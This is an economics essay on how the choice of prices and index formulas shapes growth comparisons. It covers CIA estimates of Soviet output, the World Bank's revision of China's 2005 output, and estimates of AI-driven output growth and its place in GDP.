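Noren writes in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that American policymakers in the 1950s were obsessed with the prospect that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in total output and military production. How close that seemed depended heavily on whether output was valued in dollars or rubles. Bergson's figures imply that Soviet output rose by 27 percent relative to American output between 1955 and 1965. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have caught up in about 1988 if output was measured in dollars, and in about 2009 if it was measured in rubles.

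For years the public saw only the geometric mean. In 1959 the economist Morris Bornstein gave a congressional committee all three figures: Soviet output in 1955 was 53 percent of American output in dollar prices, 27 percent in ruble prices and 38 percent by the mean. His dollar figure is higher than Bergson's mainly because he valued the food that farm households grew for themselves at close to retail prices. President Kennedy was using the mean when he said in July 1961 that Soviet output in 1959 had been 47 percent of the American level.

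Soviet economists preferred the dollar figure, which made their country look larger. They argued that ruble prices did not have to match costs in a planned economy, so a comparison in rubles was meaningless. Greenslade called this argument specious, because the same gap appeared between the United States and Western European countries, and removing Soviet sales taxes narrowed it only slightly. Ruble prices did have serious faults, as he himself argued in 1972. Those faults are a good reason to distrust the ruble figure, but the dollar figure still does not measure Soviet capacity to make American goods.

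American specialists disagreed too. Abraham Becker of RAND wanted to drop the mean because it did not correspond to any real price system, and to publish the other two figures side by side. Greenslade thought both of those were "equally incorrect", since each assumes that a country could switch to the other's mix of goods without any change in costs. The mean assumes only that both countries could move to a mix somewhere in between, which he found at least as plausible. The CIA kept using the mean, and CIA (1966) used it to put Soviet output in 1964 at considerably less than half the American level.

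Greenslade's more useful advice was to look at the parts instead of the total. In his figures for 1960, Soviet national product was 33 percent of the American level in rubles and 66 percent in dollars. Investment was 87 percent in rubles and 131 percent in dollars. Defense spending was 96 percent in rubles and 103 percent in dollars, so the choice of prices hardly affected the comparison policymakers worried about most, though military equipment was one of the categories for which he had the fewest Soviet prices.

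The right currency also depended on what was being measured. In Greenslade's figures, defense was 8.7 percent of Soviet national product in rubles and 13.3 percent in dollars. CIA's *A Comparison of the US and Soviet Economies* explains that the dollar share is the wrong measure of the burden on the Soviet economy, because it values a large Soviet output of defense goods at high American costs. Dollars were better for comparing the size of the two military efforts, and the Defense Department relied on them for that until the end of the Cold War.

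A 1976 revision showed how separate the two questions were. The CIA raised its estimate of the defense burden from less than 8 percent of Soviet national product to between 11 and 13 percent, but the estimated dollar cost of Soviet forces hardly changed. According to Noren, about 90 percent of the increase in the ruble estimates came from better knowledge of Soviet prices and costs, not from discovering larger military programs.

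### Who shrunk China?

The World Bank and other agencies run the International Comparison Program, which collects prices around the world to calculate purchasing power parities. China's parity with the United States is the number of yuan needed to buy what one dollar buys there. In 2007 the World Bank put China's output per person in 2005 at $6,757. A year later, using prices from the program's 2005 round, it cut the 2005 figure by 40 percent, to $4,088. The earlier figure was an extrapolation from older rounds, and China first took part fully in the 2005 round.

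In *Who Shrunk China?*, Feenstra, Ma and colleagues (2012) concluded that the new figure was too low. They estimated Chinese output per person at about 15 percent of the American level, compared with the World Bank's 9.8 percent. The table uses logarithms to divide that difference among their three main changes.

| Estimate for China in 2005 | Output per person | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
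| World Bank | $4,088 | |
| Recalculation with the reported prices | $5,097 | 53% |
| Consumer prices adjusted for rural areas | $5,543 | 20% |
| Production measured instead of spending | $5,862 | 26% |

The biggest change is also the hardest to explain. The World Bank used a different index formula from the recalculation, and it compared countries within each region before linking the regions through a few selected countries. The formula cannot explain the low figure, because the Penn World Table, an academic database, put China at $4,736 with a formula like the recalculation's and at $4,813 with the World Bank's type of formula. The remaining possible causes are the links between regions or, as Feenstra and colleagues concede, some unknown factor.

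The second change corrects for where the prices were collected. Chinese officials gathered them in 11 cities and the surrounding areas, where many goods probably cost more than in the rest of the country. Feenstra and colleagues instead predicted Chinese prices from the relation between prices and incomes in other Asian countries. This lowered prices in five of the twelve consumer categories, including food and clothing, but raised them in four others, including medical care. Overall, the correction raised estimated total output by 9 percent. An increase is plausible, but its size depends on China having followed the same pattern as those other countries.

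The third change is from spending-based to production-based output. Spending-based output measures what a country's income can buy, while production-based output also accounts for the prices of its exports and imports. China's export prices were low compared with its import prices, so its production-based output was higher than its spending-based output. The same method lowers the American figure, and the 26 percent in the table includes that reduction.

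Feenstra and colleagues' results give little support to another cause they list, substitution bias, which is the error from ignoring that people buy more of what is cheap where they live. Correcting for it lowers estimated Chinese consumption from 5.9 to 5.3 percent of the American level with the reported prices, and leaves it at 6.4 percent with the adjusted prices.

They identify a Gerschenkron effect only in the difference between their estimate of $5,097 and the Penn World Table's $4,736. Both calculations value every country's output at a single list of average world prices. Because the Penn World Table covered more poor countries, its average prices were closer to those of developing countries, and China's output looks smaller at prices like its own. The effect can therefore account for a difference of about 8 percent between two academic estimates, but it does not explain the World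 Bank's 40 percent cut.

On the spending basis that the World Bank used, the adjusted estimate of $5,543 restores only a little over half of the amount cut, so these results do not show that the old figure was right either.

### When growth rates and comparisons disagree

Angus Maddison thought the lower 2005 figure for China was implausible because, combined with official growth rates, it implied that the Chinese had lived below subsistence level a few decades earlier. But if official statistics overstated China's growth, as Wu argued, the country would have been less poor in the past than this calculation implies.

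Growth rates and international comparisons can also conflict when all the data are accurate. Suppose country A makes 100 machines and 100 units of food every year, and a machine there costs 2 units of food. Country B makes 10 machines and 100 units of food every year, and a machine there costs 10 units of food. B then triples its output of machines.

At B's early prices, its output doubles from 200 to 400. At A's prices, it rises only from 120 to 160, or from 40 to 53 percent of A's output of 300. Applying the growth rate measured at B's prices to the initial 40 percent would give 80 percent. B's national accounts give more weight to machines because machines are expensive there.

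Oulton (2015), in *Space-Time (In)Consistency in the National Accounts*, measured how large such conflicts are. For 53 countries that joined both the 1980 and the 2005 rounds, he compared growth in their national accounts with growth based on the two sets of parities. The average difference was only 0.13 percentage points a year, but the standard deviation was 1.14 points. Argentina's output per person rose 8 percent over the 25 years in its national accounts but more than tripled based on the parities. Tanzania's rose 1.15 percent a year by one method and fell 1.12 percent a year by the other.

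In theory, the two methods agree if households facing the same prices divide their spending in the same way at every income level, and if statisticians update their weights continuously, over time and between countries. Neither condition holds exactly, but Oulton concluded that errors in the price data were probably the main cause of the conflicts. For Argentina, at least, different weights alone seem unlikely to explain so large a difference.

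Current comparisons limit the Gerschenkron effect by using the prices of both countries. The International Comparison Program and the OECD start with a Fisher index for each pair of countries. These indexes are not consistent with one another, because comparing A with B directly can give a different result from comparing each with C. Statisticians therefore take the geometric mean of the results through every country in the group, a procedure known as GEKS after the economists who developed it. If B is 50 percent of A directly and 60 percent by way of C, the three-country result is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 53 percent. (The direct result counts twice because A and B are themselves two of the three countries.)

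A single list of world prices does less to correct the effect for poor countries, because such a list tends to resemble the prices of richer ones. In the data that Feenstra and colleagues used, consumption per person in Tajikistan was 6.0 percent of the American level at average world prices and 4.7 percent by GEKS. For China the figures were 5.9 and 5.7 percent.

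## What does the Soviet precedent imply for valuing AI-driven growth?

Moorsteen found that Soviet machinery output, measured at 1928 prices, grew 38 percent a year between 1928 and 1937. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted AI output in the United States grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. Spending on AI computing grew by a little over 140 percent a year, from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Most of the difference between AI output growth and spending growth comes from a steep fall in the estimated price of AI, so the choice of prices matters at least as much as it did for Soviet machinery.

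### From 140 percent to 2,000 percent

AI companies use computing for training, which creates and improves models, and for inference, which runs the finished models for users. Korinek and McKelvey start from the electricity that data centers consume, work out how long the chips ran, and value that time at chip rental rates. They assume an even split between training and inference because companies reveal little about how they divide their computing.

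The inference estimate uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. It takes the lowest price per million tokens (fragments of words) in each tier of test performance and links monthly Fisher indexes of those prices. The index falls 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens of a given quality as a year earlier. Models' answers to test questions also become about 2.2 times as long each year, which reduces the gain to roughly 16 times. Multiplying this gain by the 2.4-fold growth in spending gives 39-fold growth in inference output.

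Training has no market price, so Korinek and McKelvey multiply the growth in physical computing capacity by an estimate of algorithmic progress. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

| Growth over the previous year (times) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Physical computing capacity | 3.1 | 3.1 |
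| Inference output | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| Training output | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Total AI output | 23.9 | 23.7 |

The inference figure is calculated in monthly steps with updated prices, so it doesn't depend on any single year's prices. But the total is in effect an early-price index, because it weights the growth of inference and training by their early shares of spending (half each). By this measure, total output grew 23.9 times in 2024. It would have grown 14.4 times at late prices and 18.5 times by the Fisher index. The headline figure therefore includes its own Gerschenkron effect, because inference grew faster than training and its price fell faster.

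Korinek and McKelvey also treat the AI sector as a separate country that imports electricity and labor and exports AI services. They call its net output AI GDP and put it at $42 billion in 2023 and $251 billion in 2025. In 2023 dollars, the 2025 figure becomes $31.2 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy. In 2025 dollars, the same index would leave 2025 at $251 billion and put 2023 at $0.34 billion. Growth is 744-fold in both versions, but no one could have earned or spent the $31.2 trillion.

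A direct comparison of 2023 with 2025 would fail the same way as Fenoaltea's calculation for steel. At 2025 prices, the AI services and training of 2023 were worth about $1.5 billion, while the electricity and labor they used cost more than $4 billion, assuming input prices did not change. Subtracting these inputs would make the sector's 2023 output negative. Korinek and McKelvey avoid this by chaining.

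### Other estimates of the price of AI

*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026), a policy brief on the same estimates, identifies algorithmic progress as the largest source of growth, ahead of new data centers and better chips. Inference output grew 39-fold while computing capacity grew about threefold, so output per unit of computing must have grown more than 12-fold each year.

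That is much faster than direct estimates of algorithmic progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given test performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate algorithmic progress, they looked only at open models, where competition should keep profit margins low, and adjusted for falling hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.2 for inference, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8, and notes that this is close to the rate for training.

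If better algorithms tripled inference output per unit of computing each year, total inference output would have grown about ninefold a year, close to the rate for training. Total AI output would then have grown by roughly 800 percent a year, and the choice of price year would hardly affect that rate. Part of the larger figure may reflect sellers cutting their margins. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins did not change much, but admit that they have little information about them.

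Two newer price indexes fall much more slowly. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) divides the token prices of leading models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The adjusted price fell 38.5 percent a year between March 2023 and March 2026, compared with 24.5 percent for token prices alone. The adjustment is fragile because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 130 to 150 points is a 15 percent improvement, but if zero were set 100 points higher, the same rise would be from 30 to 50, or 67 percent.

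Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared two standard methods of measuring AI model prices from January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each existing model, fell only about 7 percent a year. A hedonic index, which estimates how price varies with capability and then how the price of a given capability changes over time, fell about 40 percent a year. New models usually launched at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, so a matched-model index misses most of the improvement.

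The table applies each rate to spending growth of 2.4 times. The periods differ, so it shows only how sensitive the result is.

| Price index | Fall in price a year | Implied growth in inference output a year (times) |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 80–90% | 12–24 |
| Zhu, hedonic | 40% | 4.0 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | 38.5% | 3.9 |
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 2.6 |

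The fastest rates of price decline come from tracking the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, so they describe the prices facing a buyer who is content with that score and always switches to the cheapest supplier. Zhu objects that a price index for the national accounts has to cover everything on sale, and many buyers choose newer, more expensive models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. For total AI output, the indexes that fall more slowly seem safer, although none of them is precise.

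### An economy in which AI is 1 percent of output

Suppose AI makes up 1 percent of an economy's final output. In one year, spending on AI rises to 2.4 times its initial level and the quantity of AI to 21 times, so its price falls by 89 percent. The output of everything else grows 2 percent at constant prices.

At early prices, AI's late output is worth 21 percent of the economy's original total output and everything else is worth 101 percent, so the economy has grown 22 percent. At late prices, AI made up only 0.1 percent of the original total, and growth is 4.3 percent. The Fisher index gives 12.8 percent.

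The Törnqvist index, named after the Finnish statistician Leo Törnqvist, is the other formula that economists commonly recommend. It takes the logarithm of each good's quantity relative, weights it by the average of the good's early and late spending shares, and adds up the results:

- logarithm of total growth = Σ (average spending share × logarithm of the quantity relative)

AI's share of spending rises from 1 to 2.3 percent, averaging 1.66 percent. Multiplying that average by the logarithm of 21, which is 3.04, gives AI's contribution of 0.051. Everything else contributes 0.019, and the total of 0.070 corresponds to growth of 7.3 percent.

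| Method | Growth if AI quantity grows 21 times | Growth if AI quantity grows 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| Early prices | 22.0% | 5.0% |
| Late prices | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Fisher index | 12.8% | 4.4% |
| Törnqvist index | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Fisher index, chained quarterly | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Fisher index, chained monthly | 7.0% | 4.2% |

The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes normally give almost the same answer because their formulas are nearly equivalent for small changes, but a 21-fold increase is far too large for that. Half of the Fisher calculation uses early prices, at which AI adds 20 percentage points to growth. The Törnqvist formula uses the logarithm of the 21-fold increase, 3.04, and the logarithm grows much more slowly than the quantity itself. When the indexes are calculated in monthly steps, AI quantity rises by only 29 percent at a time and the disagreement disappears.

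The last column uses the fourfold growth that Zhu's hedonic index implies. With that estimate, the gap between growth measured at early prices and at late prices shrinks from almost 18 percentage points to little more than one. The estimate of how much AI has improved can therefore matter more than the choice of price year. Similarly, the choice of price year explained less than a quarter of the exaggeration in official figures for Soviet industry.

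Monthly chaining gives 7.0 percent only if AI's price and quantity change at a steady rate through the year. The result would differ if they changed in sequence, even with the same prices and quantities at the start and end of the year. If all the growth in quantity came first, while AI was still about 1 percent of spending, and AI's price then recovered enough to bring spending to its final level, chained growth would be about 5 percent. If the price rose first and the quantity grew afterwards, when AI was over 2 percent of spending, chained growth would be between 9 and 10 percent.

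The gap would also disappear if the price of AI stopped falling. Spending would then have to grow 21 times, just as the quantity does, and total growth would be 22 percent at either year's prices. Korinek and McKelvey expect something like this if AI becomes a close substitute for human labor, because buyers would compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's models. Growth in AI output would show up in GDP much more directly.

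### Why AI sold to firms hardly enters GDP

In the invented economy, all AI is final output, but real businesses buy much of it to make other goods and services, and GDP excludes such inputs to avoid double counting.

Suppose law firms buy all the AI and sell households services worth 100 in both years. They spend 1 on AI in the first year and 2.4 in the second, which buys 21 times as much. At early prices, the AI industry's output rises from 1 to 21, while the law firms' value added falls from 99 to 79. At late prices, AI output rises from 0.1 to 2.4, while the law firms' value added falls from 99.9 to 97.6. The total is 100 in both years at either set of prices, so the choice of prices for AI changes only how statisticians divide output between the two industries.

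GDP rises if AI helps the lawyers do more work, or if fewer people can serve the same clients and the rest produce something else. Lower costs may also lead to lower prices for clients. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found some sign of this in the US accounts. In 2022 and 2023, prices rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in the industries that used AI most than in other industries. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI was the cause, and few firms had used the newest kind of AI for long by then.

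Some AI enters GDP directly. Households buy subscriptions, foreign customers buy exports, and the accounts can treat model development as investment. Whether a firm's spending on AI counts directly too is partly a matter of convention. According to Bontadini and colleagues, a firm that pays for AI by use is buying an input, but under the 2025 revision of the international rules, a software license of a year or more is an asset that the firm owns. They argue that pay-per-use fees are in substance rent for capital that the firm does not own. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes recording AI services as a separate input, so that statisticians could at least see which industries depend on them.

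Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvement in AI had passed directly into final output, it would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, which they present as an upper bound. The table repeats the calculation with their AI GDP figures and a US GDP of roughly $28 trillion in 2023, $29 trillion in 2024 and $31 trillion in 2025, holding everything else constant.

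| Percentage points added to growth | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early prices | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| Late prices | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Fisher index | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Törnqvist index | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The published figures are close to the results of an annual Fisher index. They are an upper bound on how much of the improvement reaches final buyers, but not on what other formulas could show, because an index using early prices would give higher figures.

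### Could GDP grow slowly after full automation?

Philip Trammell of Epoch AI argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) that chained GDP could grow slowly even if machines did all the work and the output of every existing good grew extremely fast. Chained growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their current shares of spending. A new good has almost no share when it first appears, so its early growth adds very little to the average. As people get more than enough of the older goods, they spend a larger share of their money on the new one. If its output grows slowly, it then pulls down the average.

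In one simple example, an economy produces only food, and output grows 5 percent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows 1 percent a year once they are common. People eventually have so much food that they spend nearly everything on music, and GDP growth falls toward 1 percent. Trammell and Jones (2026) point out in *When GDP Misleads* that a world without quartets would end up with far higher GDP, although its people would be worse off.

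An earlier version, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell 2025), includes automation. Output of the only good grows 2 percent a year until a new technology automates its production and makes a second good possible. Productivity in both then grows 30 percent a year for 14 years. People want no more of the first good, so all the extra capacity goes into the second, and each person ends up with 1 unit of the first and 66 of the second. After that, output of the first good doubles every year while the second stops improving. The first good accounts for one-sixty-seventh of spending, so GDP grows 100 ÷ 67, or about 1.5 percent a year.

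The arithmetic is correct, but GDP growth slows only after GDP has risen 67-fold. Statisticians tracking this economy would have seen that rise and missed only what came after it.

Trammell's 2026 essay has a more extreme example in which this objection does not apply. There is an endless line of goods, and each becomes unlimited and free at a fixed date. Let i be the time left until a good becomes free. With the preferences he assumes, people buy only goods with i below 1, and:

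- the good's share of spending is −4i ln(i)
- its output grows at a rate of −1 ÷ (i ln(i))

The two multiply to 4 for every good, so GDP always grows at a rate of 4, or 400 percent per unit of time. Each good's growth rate becomes infinite, but by then people spend nothing on it. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) also uses a steady arrival of new goods to explain why measured growth has been so stable.

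For this to happen with AI, spending would have to move away from whatever is growing fastest. If AI output grows 21-fold each year, AI will add more than about one percentage point to chained growth once its share of final spending exceeds a third of one percent. So far, spending on AI is instead growing much faster than the economy. If the invented economy continued at the same rates for five years, AI would make up 42 percent of spending. Trammell's mechanism could therefore operate later, when people have as much of the AI-produced goods as they want.

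In a comment on the 2025 post, Jess Riedel thought the example was basically Baumol's cost disease, in which industries with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending. Trammell largely agreed, but added that the slow industry need not depend on human workers, because machines could also be slow to improve at making a new product. He did not think this was a strong reason to expect slow growth. In 2026 he gave a 50% chance that growth never exceeds about ten times its current rate, partly because goods in fixed supply, such as beaches or historical artifacts, might hold it back.

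### Does GDP track the goods that changed least?

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth 2021) argues more broadly that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, and that it would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, notes that US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though the electronics on his desk would have cost a fortune at 1960 prices. He attributes this to statisticians' use of recent prices, at which all the electronics of 1960 are worth almost nothing.

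His example has two goods, apples and brass, with 3 units of each at a price of $1. The price of brass then falls to 10 cents and its output rises to 15 units, while apples stay the same. The economy grows by a factor of 3 at early prices but 1.36 at late prices. This is the Gerschenkron effect, although he does not use the name. *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (Wentworth 2024) makes the same comparison for electronics, using 1984 and 2024 prices.

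Wentworth acknowledges that the US figures are chained, but thinks his conclusion still holds roughly over long periods. Chaining makes more difference than he allows. If brass became cheaper and more plentiful at a steady rate, a chained index would show growth by a factor of 1.95, much closer to the midpoint between his two results than to the lower one.

His claim also confuses a good's price with its weight in the index. A chained index weights each good by spending, which is price times quantity. If a good's price halves every year while its output doubles, its share of spending and its contribution to growth stay the same. In the invented economy, AI accounts for less than 2 percent of average spending but about 70 percent of chained growth, because it changes far more than anything else. Growth would not be smooth, since it would jump from 2 to 7 percent.

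In the discussion under *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, one commenter similarly argued that an innovation buyers value highly keeps its weight because people keep spending on it. Wentworth replied that goods whose prices do not fall still end up with much larger weights. He is right about goods on which total spending shrinks, as in his example, where brass falls from half of spending to a third. Trammell's argument is limited by the same condition. Both arguments apply once people have had enough of a cheap good, but not to AI while spending on it is growing rapidly.

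Wentworth suggests that early prices are the best guide to how strange the future would look to people today. Trammell replied that if someone found a cheap way to make caviar and a car that ran on it, GDP at this year's prices could grow enormously without the world looking strange.

### Is extra AI worth less and less?

The caviar example also points to a problem with the AI figures. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, notes that more speed and power may be very useful up to a point and much less useful beyond it. A 2,000 percent rise in quality-adjusted output therefore need not mean an equal rise in value to users.

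Prices already account for part of this. In the invented economy, buyers increase their use of AI 21-fold only when its price falls by 89 percent, which suggests that the last units are worth far less to them than the first. If demand did not shift and had constant elasticity between the two points, the additional AI would be worth 4.9 percent of the original output, compared with 20 percent at early prices and 2.3 percent at late ones. Adding 2 percent for the rest of the economy gives growth of almost 7 percent, close to the chained result. Demand probably did shift as more people learned to use AI, so this is only an illustration.

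Changing the prices used to measure growth cannot correct a bad measure of quality. Korinek and McKelvey's figure of 39-fold growth in inference measures how much more AI of a given performance buyers could have obtained with the money they spent. Many of them bought better models instead, and presumably did not want 39 times as much text from last year's models. The figure converts their spending on better models into a quantity of AI of that given performance, at a rate that depends on test scores. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain.

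A completed task would be a better unit than a token, since it is closer to what a user pays for. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price per completed task, which would mean that AI output grew little faster than spending. But that evidence is thin. Zhu applied a single measurement of each model's token use to all earlier months, and the data cover only 14 of the 87 models in a rival study by Emberson and Roodman. That study found that the cost of completing a task had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

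### Where the Soviet comparison fails

Soviet officials set prices, whereas AI companies mostly set their own in competition with one another. A price buyers accept freely is better evidence of what a product is worth to them than one a ministry approved.

AI prices still have faults. Bontadini and colleagues gave less weight to six models that they thought had launched at temporary premiums, and left out DeepSeek's R1 because its very low price was an attempt to enter the market. Large customers often negotiate private discounts, which Zhu could not observe. Many people use AI for free, so they pay no price at all. (Korinek and McKelvey's estimate includes free use because they begin with computing and not with sales.)

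The American accounts are also chained, so official US growth figures cannot build up a Gerschenkron effect over decades the way Soviet figures at 1926/27 prices did. But annual steps may be too long for a product whose quantity grows 21-fold in a year, as the difference between 12.8 and 7.0 percent in the invented economy shows. AI prices are available every month, unlike Soviet machinery prices, so statisticians could use shorter steps.

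New products cause opposite errors in the two cases. Soviet factories recorded new machines at inflated prices, which made growth look too fast. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software for its consumer price index by following existing products, without a hedonic adjustment. If a new AI model costs the same as an old one and does twice as much, this method shows no fall in price, and real growth looks too slow.

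Tractors could be compared by weight and horsepower. AI has no equally direct measure of quality, and the test scores used instead can be inflated. AI companies reported about a quarter of the scores in Zhu's data themselves, and like Soviet managers, they have a reason to look good on the measure others use to judge them. Answers to test questions can also end up in the material used for training. When Zhu removed six suspect tests, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated annual fall in prices became much smaller under two of three methods.

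### What estimates of AI growth should report

The Soviet dispute lasted for decades partly because people quoted growth rates without saying which prices they were based on. A growth rate for AI should come with its price year or, if it is chained, with the formula and the length of each step. Reporting that output grew 24-fold in 2024 at early prices and 14-fold at late prices, rather than giving only the first figure, shows how much the result depends on the choice of prices. The two figures bound only the effect of the price year, so an estimate also needs a range for quality improvement, which is now the larger source of uncertainty.

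The right figure also depends on whether the question is about production potential or welfare, and the $31.2 trillion has little to do with either. Production potential, meaning how much more AI the country's data centers could supply, has to be estimated for a stated mix of AI services. A measure of welfare, or whether people are better off, should count final goods and services and leave out the AI that firms use to make them.

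These distinctions would matter most if governments tied laws to growth statistics. Trammell has suggested policies that take effect only when an economic measure crosses a threshold, such as a basic income that begins to rise once capital receives 80 percent of national income. In the invented economy, a similar rule with a threshold of 10 percent GDP growth would take effect if growth were measured at early prices or with an annual Fisher index, but not at late prices or with a Törnqvist index, so the legislature would have to write the formula into the law.
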